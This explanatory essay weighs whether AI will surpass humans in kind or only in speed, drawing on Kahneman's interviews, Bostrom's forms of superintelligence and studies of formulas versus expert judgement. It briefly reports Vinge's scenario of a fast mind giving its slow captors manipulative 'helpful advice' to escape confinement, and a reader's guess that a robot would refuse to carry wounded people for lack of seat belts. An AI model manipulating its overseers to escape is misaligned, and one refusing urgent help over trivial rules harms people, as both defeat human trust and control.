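# Will AI surpass human intelligence in kind, or only in speed? Kahneman's scepticism and the case for and against near-term human-level machine thought

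## What would it mean to surpass human intelligence in kind?

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field people care about. Researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will build such a machine, and about what exceeding human performance would mean. A machine might do what people do in a fraction of the time, or it might surpass them in kind by doing intellectual work they could not do even with far more time. In 2020 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for bringing the psychology of judgement into that field, thought artificial intelligence (AI) was very far from general intelligence but saw no limit to what it could eventually do. Separating a few ideas that are often grouped together helps explain how he could hold both opinions.

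### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used a dog to illustrate the difference between speed and kind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, then wrote, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He did not answer directly, though he plainly expected the answer to be no.

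Vinge raised the question while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked away. He imagined a person confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge called this advantage in speed "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speeding up a mind equivalent to a human one. He could not say precisely what it would be like, and he thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak form.

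He added in brackets that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast, "we might see something different". On his view, then, the dog is limited by how its mind works, and extra time helps only a mind that can use it. The example leaves open whether any possible mind could be to people what people are to dogs.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded Vinge's two categories to three, and his terms have become standard. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality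 superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

The simplest example of the speed form is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies one particular brain in enough detail to think as that brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it completes a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are roughly right, since five hours at 10,000 times is 50,000 hours, or between five and six years of nonstop work, and eight hours at a million times is a little over 900 years.

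At a more modest speedup of 1,000 times, a mind would do a year of human thinking in just under nine hours. It would get exactly as far as the same person would in a year, because the speedup gives it no new ability. It would have proved any theorem the person could have proved in eleven months, but it would still be stuck on any problem the person could never solve, however long they had. The rest of the world would not speed up either, so a laboratory test that takes an hour would feel to such a mind like a wait of about six weeks.

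Collective superintelligence is the form with familiar counterparts, since companies, governments and academic fields already do things that no single member could. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes it as especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Adding members or organising them better strengthens it. A participant in the discussion under the summary pointed out an oddity in the definition. Bostrom measures superintelligence in general against human beings but the collective form against the best "current" system, so the standard rises whenever human institutions improve.

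Quality is the hardest of the three to define. The summary describes it as the capacity to carry out intellectual tasks that humans "just can't in practice". Bostrom explains it by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental capacity with people who lack it. Someone with congenital amusia, for example, may be fully able in other ways but unable to recognise or hum a simple tune. Bostrom suggests that there may be capacities that all humans lack in the same way. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who want to keep machines safe by limiting them, note that a machine on restricted hardware could think only at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent.

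Bostrom says the three forms differ in what he calls direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at as it stands. But he adds that their indirect reach may be the same, because any of them could eventually help create the others. A very fast human-like mind, for instance, might spend its subjective centuries designing a better kind of mind. Speed would then have led to quality, though the two would still be different.

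### What "more time" could mean

Speed and intelligence are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers the effects of speeding up a thinking agent, its surroundings, or both. If both speed up equally, they interact as before, only faster. If only the agent speeds up, it can reason more between events, and its decisions usually improve. An outside observer might well call that greater intelligence. A chess player plays better with an hour for each move than with a minute, and a spectator who could not see the clock would think they were watching two players of different strength.

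We can tell a difference in kind from a difference in speed by comparing minds after giving the human more time. Let *h*(*t*) be the chance that a person has solved a given problem after *t* hours of thought. A mind that is identical except for running *k* times faster has the chance *h*(*kt*). If *k* = 1,000, it has the same chance after one hour as the person has after a thousand. With unlimited time, both have the same chance of solving the problem. A mind that differs in quality has a different curve, which for some problems rises well above zero while the human curve stays near zero.

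On the strict reading of "in kind", the human curve *h*(*t*) stays at zero however large *t* becomes, even for a person with unlimited life, patience and paper. On the practical reading, it only has to stay near zero for any length of time that people could actually spend.

The two readings lead to different conclusions even in ordinary cases. Suppose a calculation needs 10^20 simple steps, each of which a person could do in a second. Working without sleep, the person would need about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe. The fastest supercomputers, at 10^18 steps a second, would need under two minutes. The computer has surpassed the person in kind on the practical reading, at least for this task, but not on the strict reading, because the person lacked only time. The practical reading can turn a large enough difference in speed into a difference in kind, so anyone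 who adopts it should specify how much time humans are allowed. Participants in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion raise a difficulty with the strict reading: if people can carry out any computation by hand, very slowly, it is unclear what would count as something they could "never" do.

The comparison also depends on what the humans may use besides time. They could have colleagues, textbooks and computers, and if the rules allow every tool, they could first build a superintelligence and then ask it for the answer. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, prevent this by limiting the humans to the technology of 2010. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, which is a few hundred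 thousand years of expert labour per problem. The system should also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more", and it must do this across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, which rules out the supercomputer that does one long sum.

This standard is practical and demanding, but it does not isolate quality, because a system could meet it by being enormously fast, by running as millions of copies, or by thinking in ways that people cannot. Genewein and colleagues also consider a different standard, on which a system is superintelligent if it does about equally well with or without help from a large group of humans. They set this aside, partly because it may be much harder to meet and partly because it encourages people to forget that somebody still has to want the results.

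### Matching, exceeding, and soon

"AI will overtake us" can express at least three claims, and people often argue for one with evidence for another.

One claim is that machines will match humans. A machine that does so is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than matching the best expert in every field. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many things, because present models already are, so "matching" describes the breadth of a machine's abilities better than any single score.

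A further claim is that machines will exceed humans in every area. This could be true in any of Bostrom's forms, so accepting it leaves open whether machines will surpass humans in kind. It also does not follow from the claim that machines will match humans, because they might reach the human level and stop near it, perhaps for lack of data or computing power.

The claim about timing is that all this will happen soon. It needs separate dates for when machines match human intelligence and when they exceed it. Bostrom (2009) distinguished the two in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He wrote that human-level machine intelligence did not seem imminent, and that nobody was in a position to know whether it would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. However long that took, he thought the step from there to superintelligence was likely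 to be much quicker. Vinge gave a range of dates for greater-than-human intelligence, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Genewein and colleagues discuss what might follow human-level AI "independent of when humanity hits this milestone". Kahneman's pair of opinions is less strange given that doubt about the near term is compatible with almost any view of the long run.

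### Fast and slow thinking in people

Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous a different distinction between fast and slow, which has little to do with clock speeds. In *Daniel Kahneman*, a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained it with two arithmetic problems. When a person sees 2 + 2, 4 comes to mind without effort. When the same person sees 27 × 14, a procedure comes to mind instead of an answer, and carrying it out takes work. One might multiply 27 by 10 to get 270, remember that number while multiplying 27 by 4 to get 108, and then add the two to get 378.

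Kahneman called effortless thinking System 1 and laborious thinking System 2. He said the main difference is mental effort. People have a limited capacity for mental effort, and someone working out 27 × 14 cannot do much else at the same time, because the calculation occupies short-term memory and the control of attention. He thought the word "system" was useful but a bit misleading. Neither label names a part of the brain, and System 1 is easier to think of as "a family of activities".

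Kahneman said that System 1 is in some sense much better at what it does than System 2 is at what it does. When the interviewer called System 1 instinctive, Kahneman pointed out that much of it consists of learned skills. Driving takes effort at first and later becomes automatic. A very good chess player sees only strong moves, selecting them quickly and without awareness. Even speech is largely System 1, because a speaker has an idea and the words follow without deliberate choice of each one. Kahneman assigned to System 2 abilities that he thought impossible without language and a very large brain, among them imagining futures, thinking about things that have not happened, and reasoning from "if" to "then".

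The sums also illustrate Vinge's question on a small scale. Most people cannot get 378 by waiting longer for the answer to 27 × 14 to come to mind; they have to work it out. So even within one person, some problems require a different way of thinking, and more time spent on the old way does not help. This difference is much smaller than the one between a dog and a human being, and anyone who memorised the product could move it into System 1.

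### Language models and reasoning models

The present debate centres on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which developers first train to predict text. During training, the network receives a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, typically a word or part of a word. If it gave the piece that came next a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for *p* = 0.5 and about 4.6 for *p* = 0.01, using natural logarithms. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a large part of the text on the internet. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and do tasks, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that developers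 have also trained to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Given 27 × 14, an ordinary language model may produce "378" straight away, while a reasoning model may first write down 270 and 108. Longer chains use more computation per question, so developers can now get better answers by letting a finished model work for longer, as well as by training a bigger one.

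## What did Kahneman say machines lacked?

Kahneman's best-documented remarks on AI run from January 2017 to August 2022, before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public in November 2022. He was mostly talking about deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), and his usual examples were programs that play board games. He never drew up a formal list of what such programs lacked, but in a January 2020 interview he named four missing abilities. His earlier and later remarks help explain how much weight he put on them.

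### Intuition before logic

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Kahneman discussed the match at an informal salon ten months later, and Leaf (2017) reported his remarks in the Fortune article *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI*. He was impressed that AI seemed to be "mimicking intuitive skills". Go, he said, depends on intuition far more than chess does, and playing it well is a System 1 skill. He expected AI to do the same across business, with tools such as software that would help executives judge a proposed merger.

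He added that System 2, which works more by logic, is "much easier to program" than intuition. This sounds odd given his complaint three years later that machines had no System 2. He explained part of the history in a live interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Conversations with Tyler, November 2018). Researchers had once expected perception to be easy for machines and thinking to be hard. They found the reverse, and then they found ways to handle perception, "and so thinking is difficult again".

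Early AI researchers had written programs that reasoned by explicit rules. Kahneman thought they had been moderately successful, though he said in 2020 that "reasoning by itself doesn't get you much". His complaint about System 2 makes most sense when applied to deep learning in particular. Programs could follow rules of logic, but no single system learned patterns from experience and then reasoned about what it had learned.

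### Common sense and understanding

Cowen asked Kahneman about the main obstacles to further progress. Cowen said that for driverless cars, the last 1 per cent of situations, such as a policeman waving the car on, might be very difficult. Kahneman said he couldn't evaluate that because it was a technical problem. As a psychologist, he wanted to know when a machine could simulate common sense, and whether computers understand what they are talking about.

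Kahneman said that machines without our perceptual apparatus, and without the ability to cause things by acting on the world, "can't be exactly like us". This claim is about resemblance, and a machine could be very unlike a person and still outperform one. He also said that nobody "today" would claim that even the most sophisticated programs had a sense of understanding. He was talking about the programs of 2018, so this doesn't rule out understanding in later ones.

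In the same conversation, Kahneman dismissed the idea that machines will always need people to work with them, calling it "an illusion" and again using chess as his example. After losing to a computer, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for some years that a grandmaster and a program together would beat either one alone. Kahneman said this was true for a while but no longer was, because the programs had stopped needing the grandmasters. He thought many other fields would follow, and that dermatology had already begun to.

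Within about an hour, Kahneman said both that no program understood anything and that people would soon have little to add to what programs did. Both claims can be true only if a machine can do a task well without understanding it. He thought this was true of some tasks, and he returned to the point in 2020.

### Four missing abilities

The Lex Fridman Podcast released its interview with Kahneman on 14 January 2020. Fridman, a researcher who worked on self-driving cars, asked whether engineers should build both of Kahneman's systems into robots. Kahneman replied that deep learning was more like a product of System 1 than of System 2. He said it matches patterns and is very good at anticipating what will happen next.

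The first thing Kahneman said machines lacked was reasoning. He said that deep learning had no System 2, and noted that many people regarded this as the critical gap. A network might recognise 2 + 2 as a familiar pattern, but it had no way to work through 27 × 14.

Kahneman also considered causality very important. He said deep learning had no way to represent causes, meaning or "real interaction". It is possible to predict an event without knowing what causes it. Someone who has watched a barometer for years can predict rain from a falling needle without knowing whether pushing the needle down would make it rain. Kahneman said that animals, similarly, can anticipate what is going to happen but can't explain it. He thought the achievements of deep learning would be "marvelous and very exciting, but limited" until researchers solved these problems.

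The third ability was learning from a few examples. Kahneman credited this point to Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI, who had observed that children need two or three examples where a machine needs a million. Kahneman inferred that children and machines learn in fundamentally different ways, and that a machine would need some built-in expectations before it could learn so quickly. For example, a child who hears the word "giraffe" for the first time probably assumes that it names the whole animal and not one of its ears. Kahneman was fairly sure that DeepMind was working on the problem, but he had not heard of a solution.

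The last thing Kahneman said machines lacked was contact with the world. He said that translation programs do a very good job but "really don't know what they're talking about", and that an AI would need sensation to know that. Fridman suggested that it might also need self-awareness, or even something like consciousness. Kahneman thought it needed only enough awareness of what was going on to connect its words with some perception or action. The two agreed that this was what Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls grounding.

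Fridman then asked whether a machine would need a body. Kahneman wasn't sure. He said a body would be very helpful, but perception seemed essential because it lets a learner accumulate knowledge about the world. He pointed out that a completely paralysed person could still learn a lot, and that a machine able to learn as much would be "a big deal". But he thought people learn much by anticipating the results of their own actions. Babies discover what happens when they move their hands, and people who receive artificial limbs learn to operate them impressively quickly.

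The four abilities overlap. Acting on things is one way to find out what causes what, and a learner that knows the causes can learn more from two or three examples. But a later machine could gain one or two of these abilities and lack the others. A program that proves theorems reasons without any contact with the world, while a dog interacts with the world but can't prove anything.

Kahneman's list is best read as a well-informed psychologist's view of the gaps in deep learning at the start of 2020. He was partly passing on what AI researchers and their critics were saying, and he was open about it. He also told Fridman that his own research had "contributed nothing" to understanding the complexity of problems. He spoke with more authority about how people learn, but whether a network could learn in the same way was a question for engineers.

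### Anticipation without understanding

Kahneman thought machines could do some tasks without the missing abilities. Fridman asked how hard it would be for a car to predict whether a pedestrian was about to cross the road. Kahneman was fairly optimistic, because all the cars could feed their experience into one system and each could use what the others had learned. He saw "a lot of anticipation" and "zero understanding" in Go and chess programs, and supposed that a car might likewise anticipate people without understanding them.

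Fridman disagreed. He had watched hundreds of hours of video of people crossing streets, and said that pedestrians look at an approaching car before they step out and then look away. Kahneman recognised this as a move in a game of chicken. By looking away, the pedestrian commits to crossing and forces the driver to stop. He conceded that if a car needed a model of the human mind to cope with that, the problem was "a lot harder".

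Kahneman thought driving was probably much more complicated than Go. Go is endlessly complicated, but its rules constrain it tightly, whereas the real world has far fewer constraints and many more potential surprises. A driver has to recognise the kind of situation they are in and apply the relevant knowledge, and Kahneman agreed that this required a more complicated system than anyone had.

A lack of understanding would also make it hard for machines and people to share work. If there were problems that only people could solve, the machine would have to recognise them and call for help. Kahneman thought it must be very difficult to program a machine to recognise that it is in trouble when it doesn't understand the problem. Even so, he expected the person in such a partnership to become "superfluous within a fairly short time", because a machine advanced enough to be of real help might not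 need that person for long.

### What he meant by "very far"

When Fridman asked for a good test of machine intelligence, Kahneman gave what he called the standard definition of artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do anything people can do and do it better. This is much more demanding than the median-human standard of Genewein and colleagues. When Kahneman said that "we are very far from" general intelligence, he meant far from machines that surpass people at everything. A machine that only matched people could have been much closer, and he gave no separate estimate for it.

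As evidence, he pointed to how narrow existing programs were. He said specialised software already beat people easily in many domains. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, was much more general, since it had learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. But Kahneman still called it "extraordinarily narrow". Conversation with wit, humour, allusions and new metaphors would have impressed him more, but he thought purely factual conversation was easy.

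Some well-known lines from this interview need to be attributed with care, because the cleaner of two online transcripts does not mark who is speaking. *Transcript for Daniel Kahneman*, from the Artificial Intelligence podcast, labels the speakers and attributes to Kahneman the remark that we are "quite far from something that can in every domain think like a human". Software evidently produced those labels and may have merged two voices, so the exact wording is uncertain as a quotation from him. The uncertainty matters little, since he had made the same point a few sentences earlier in answer to Fridman's question.

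The more important claim, that neural networks will hit a limit, appears to be Fridman's. Kahneman said it was an interesting question whether deep learning was approaching its limits, and asked Fridman for his opinion. Fridman replied that LeCun expected pattern matching to start to look like System 2 without much change to the networks' design. Fridman sided with the majority, who thought the networks would hit a limit.

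Kahneman was surprised to hear this about LeCun, whom he had heard play down the field's achievements to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. But when Fridman added that LeCun expected neural networks to be a huge part of the final answer, Kahneman called that "very likely", because "pattern matching is so much of what's going on". So he thought deep learning was missing something important, but that whatever eventually worked would probably be built largely from neural networks. Attributing Fridman's line to Kahneman overstates his scepticism.

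### His refusal to forecast

Fridman relayed LeCun's metaphor for progress towards human-level AI, in which researchers can see one or two mountain peaks ahead, but there may be a few more behind those, or thousands. Kahneman called this "a very good answer". By contrast, the views of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had long predicted human-level machines by 2029, struck him as "off the wall". He thought the people doing the work, such as Hassabis and LeCun, were fairly realistic.

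Near the end of the interview, Kahneman said he found the prospect of human-level or superhuman machines fascinating, exciting and also terrifying, and that he would not be around to see it. He added that "predictions about it are silly", because nobody has any idea what AI will look like in 30 years.

These remarks conflict a little. If nobody can see 30 years ahead, nobody can rule out Kurzweil's date, which was only nine years away. Kahneman did not say which of Kurzweil's ideas he had in mind, and he may have been objecting to Kurzweil's confidence in them. Kahneman used "very far" to describe the distance between AlphaZero and a machine that could do everything, and he gave no number of years. He had just told Fridman that what impressed him most about AI was its speed. The step from solving chess to solving Go had come so quickly that he found it "bewildering", though he acknowledged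 that progress might be about to slow down.

None of this implied a limit on what machines could do, and Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, had already told economists that he saw no reason to set one. He had doubts about the systems that existed at the time and about whether anyone could predict when better ones would come.

### "Clearly AI is going to win"

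In May 2021 Kahneman gave an interview to the British newspaper the Observer about *Noise*, his new book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein on unwanted variation in human judgement. The headline of Tim Adams's (2021) article, *Clearly AI is going to win*, came from Kahneman's own remarks, in which he also said "It's not even close".

The newspaper added the words "against human intelligence" in square brackets after "win". Kahneman did not say in that sentence what AI would win at or against whom. Just before it, Adams had asked about the dangers of using AI to augment or replace human judgement. Kahneman answered that some medical specialties were in danger of being replaced, at least in diagnosis, and he wondered what would happen to human leadership once an AI demonstrably had far better business judgement. His remark can therefore be read as a claim about judgement and decisions at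 least as easily as one about intelligence in general.

Other outlets repeated the broader version. Futurism's *Not With a Whimper, But a "Duh"* kept the brackets but said a battle between AI and humans would be a blowout. Within four days, a headline on NDTV's *Augmented Human* page, dated 20 May 2021, had dropped the brackets and presented the editor's gloss as part of Kahneman's claim that AI would win against human intelligence.

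Kahneman began his answer by saying, "I have learned never to make forecasts," and he doubted that anyone could make them. He gave no date, but he expected massive disruption because the technology was developing very rapidly, "possibly exponentially", while people are "linear". Earlier in the interview, talking about the pandemic, he had said that exponential change is almost impossible for people to grasp. Something that starts at 1 and gains 1 every year reaches 11 after ten years, while something that doubles every year reaches 1,024. If AI was growing exponentially, people who expected linear growth would badly underestimate it, which gave him a reason to distrust intuitive forecasts, including his own.

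### "A decade or two"

Fifteen months later he did give a rough date, though only for one task. In August 2022, in Bloomberg Línea's *AI Will One Day Make Better Decisions than CEOs*, he said that AI might be able to evaluate complicated business proposals at least as well as a chief executive in "a decade or two" (about 2032 to 2042). He expected a lot of resistance from the leaders whose decisions were at stake. Bloomberg Línea edited the interview and translated the text from Portuguese, so the substance is more reliable than the exact words.

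He also said that AI would soon be better than people "because it learns faster". In 2020 he had said that children learn quickly and machines don't. He meant two different things by learning fast. Children need few examples, which researchers call sample efficiency, while machines get through their examples quickly. In 2022 Kahneman was referring to the machine's ability to accumulate information much faster than any individual can. A machine that needs a million examples but handles ten thousand a second finishes in under two minutes, while a child who needs three may wait a week to come across them. The machine loses this advantage where examples are scarce, as when a company has made only four large acquisitions for it to learn from.

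### What changed after 2020

Kahneman spoke to Cowen and Fridman mainly about what machines lacked. In two later interviews, in 2021 and 2022, he spoke about what machines would do to doctors, executives and organisations, and he sounded surer of the outcome. He neither repeated nor withdrew his earlier claim about the four missing abilities.

Some of the difference probably comes from the questions. Fridman builds AI systems and asked what it would take to build a mind, while the later interviewers asked about decisions in organisations, the subject of *Noise*. Well before 2021, Kahneman also expected machines to displace people, as his remarks about chess to Cowen and Fridman show. In 2018 he already held the confident view in the Observer headline, while also saying that no program understood anything.

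He kept up with the field. *Panels and Podcasts*, a list of public discussions about fast and slow thinking in AI, includes a 2020 panel with him, LeCun and two other pioneers of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It also lists a workshop panel he joined later that year with Marcus, whose criticism he had borrowed. In December 2021 he gave an invited interview on human and machine intelligence at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The following summer he told Bloomberg Línea that AI was probably what fascinated him most.

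Kahneman's view of language models after ChatGPT is much less certain, because the evidence is largely second-hand. *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman* (2023) is a blogger's account of hours spent discussing with him what his ideas mean for AI and leadership. It advises that organisations will succeed with AI if they understand how both people and machines think, but this advice is the blogger's own and can't safely be attributed to Kahneman. He died in March 2024, before developers released the first reasoning models, so he was not describing them when he said that deep learning had no System 2.

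## Why did Kahneman expect machines to judge better than people?

In September 2017, Kahneman commented on a paper by the economist Colin Camerer at a conference on the economics of AI held by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. He also addressed a question that kept coming up there, whether anything would remain that only people could do. He thought not. In his view the brain is a computer, so another computer should be able to match it, and should beat it easily because the brain is noisy.

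### A computer made of meat

Kahneman called the brain "a wonderful computer" that happens to be made of meat. It works in parallel and is extraordinarily efficient, he said, "but there is no magic there". He therefore found it hard to imagine that, with enough data, there would still be things only humans could do. He attributed AI's limits at the time to the field's youth, since deep learning had taken off only eight years earlier, and asked his audience to imagine AI in fifty years.

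This argument is about what is possible. If thinking is computation, some machine can do the same computation, but engineers may not have the method or the data to build it. Kahneman assumed that the brain is only a computer without defending the claim, so anyone who denies it will reject the argument. Even if he was right, the argument shows only that machines could match people. He expected them to do better because human judgment is noisy.

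### Why noise costs so much

Kahneman said that people's main characteristic is that they are very noisy. Show them the same thing twice and they respond differently. A standard equation shows how much this matters:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose a doctor's predictions of how long patients will stay in hospital are 2 days too long on average, with noise of 4 days. Her mean squared error is 2² + 4² = 20, of which noise contributes 16. If four such doctors have independent noise, averaging their predictions divides the 16 by four but doesn't change the bias, so the error falls to 8. A program that always gave the doctor's average judgement of a case would have no noise, so its error would be 4.

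A real program would copy her imperfectly. If it leaves out something useful that she notices, its error grows, but it is still more accurate than she is as long as the increase is less than 16. This is why Kahneman could say that even an algorithm that "does not do very well" may do better than people. He advised replacing humans with algorithms "whenever possible". Where it isn't possible, he wanted people to imitate an algorithm by following a disciplined, regular process.

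### Clinicians against formulas

The evidence for this is much older than deep learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. Camerer (2017), in *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics*, counts 22 such studies and says the rule beat or tied the average clinician in every one. Meehl had counted one as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have been a tie.

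In one of the studies, a researcher named Burgess predicted whether prisoners would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 facts about each, such as the crime and the length of the sentence, pointed towards success or failure. Pollock gives the results in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. When the count predicted success, it was right 76 per cent of the time, and two prison psychiatrists did slightly better, at 85 and 80 per cent. When it predicted failure, it was right 69 per cent of the time, against 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful, so they may have avoided the hardest ones. Burgess did not report how often they used this option.

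Kahneman also relied on the finding that a model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the scores, without using the true diagnoses. He then checked both against the diagnoses, and 86 per cent of the equations were more accurate than the psychologist they modelled. When he fitted the equations to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent were still more accurate than their psychologist.

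The equations were slightly more accurate than the psychologists because they weighed the scores in the same way but were not affected by boredom, fatigue or distraction. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, compared with .31 for the typical equation, where 1 would be perfect.

In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that mechanical rules were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians. The rules were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. In many studies the two were about equally good, but even then a lower cost would be a reason to use the rule.

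This evidence supports Kahneman's advice to use formulas better than it supports his claim that noise, rather than bias, is the main problem. In Goldberg's data, a simple formula with better weights reached .44, so removing each psychologist's inconsistency closed only a small part of the gap. Kahneman's later book also counts lasting disagreements between judges as noise. Averaging all 29 psychologists removes most of those disagreements too, but the average reached only .35. The rest of the gap came largely from weighing the scores badly in ways the psychologists shared, and that would count as bias in the equation.

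University admissions show the same pattern. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a committee whose ratings of applicants correlated .19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. According to Camerer, a model of the committee's ratings reached .25, while a formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's college reached .48. The sample was small and included only students who were admitted and stayed, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

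### What a formula leaves out

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection, which is that a formula built from past cases leaves out facts that rarely come up. A formula might give a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

A reader made a similar point in a comment on Digitopoly's *Kahneman on AI versus Humans*, a blog post with a video of the 2017 remarks. After an emergency in Las Vegas, people had carried the wounded in taxis and the backs of trucks. The reader thought a robot that had never encountered such a case would have refused because there were no seat belts. This was only a guess about an imaginary robot, but human judgement should be most valuable in cases like this.

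Part of what a formula discards also appears to be useful. Camerer reports that only about 40 per cent of the variation that models of experts leave out is random. The rest is consistent but may be unrelated to the outcome. In one study of managers who forecast product sales and coupon use, the part of their forecasts that a model could not reproduce had a correlation of about .30 with the actual results. Averaging the managers' forecasts with a statistical model's worked much better than using the model alone.

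### Do people improve a good program by correcting it?

But people may see exceptions like the broken leg more often than they occur. If Kahneman's advice is right, someone who corrects a good program will mostly add mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

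On average, combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations, but when the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46.

In one study, adding human judgement to an AI's reduced accuracy on one task and improved it on another. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people managed 55 per cent, and the two together reached 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

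Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since studied generative AI. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of them in their earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage, so the exact figures are provisional. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comparison was exploratory.

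Some teams do beat their best member. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly, compared with slightly more than a third for people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team. Only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI answers, so people mostly helped by choosing which answer to trust.

So the prediction holds for the most common arrangement, in which a person has the last word, as long as the program is the better judge. The person then makes the program's results worse on average. The prediction fails when people know more than the program or are good at telling which of several programs to believe.

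### Language models are noisy too

The program Kahneman had in mind was "noise free". Goldberg's equations met that standard, because the same 11 scores always gave the same answer. A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that answers can vary even at temperature zero, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way hardware batches requests.

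Recent studies disagree about whether models are noisier than people, largely because they compare different things. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) and *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) both found less variation between repeated runs of a model than between different people, but this compares a single judge with many. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that people's answers were very stable when they retook a personality test, while those of four models, including GPT-4o, varied far more over 100 runs. These are older models, though, and a personality test is an odd measure of judgement, since a person has a lasting personality to report.

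Consistency can also be worthless. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), two recent models from the AI company Anthropic scored the same 89 passages five times each. Claude Opus 5's scores for a passage typically varied somewhat, while Claude Sonnet 5's mostly did not vary because it kept giving zero. A small hackathon study by Ng, Reese and Zeneli, *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, found two models whose predictions of legal decisions hardly varied but were right about as often as chance.

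Rewording a case without changing its substance adds another kind of noise. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measured how often informal or untidy writing changed models' choices between two options. Most single types of untidiness changed about 2 per cent of a GPT model's verdicts, but one type changed 12 per cent of a Llama model's, even with random sampling switched off. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that models were unreliable when tested on 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios.

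Developers can easily reduce this noise by asking many times in many wordings and averaging the answers, but considerable bias would remain. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) analysed 2.8 million responses from 45 models and found answers consistent with known cognitive biases in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of situations. Bias also matters more when everyone uses the same program, because hospitals that rely on one model will all make its mistakes, whereas the biases of different doctors partly cancel out.

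### Would a robot be wiser?

Kahneman ended his remarks by describing a novelist who was planning a love triangle between two humans and a robot and had asked him how the robot would differ from the people. He said the robot would reason better about statistics and be less taken with stories, would have more emotional intelligence, and would be wiser. He explained that "wisdom is breadth" and that people are narrow thinkers.

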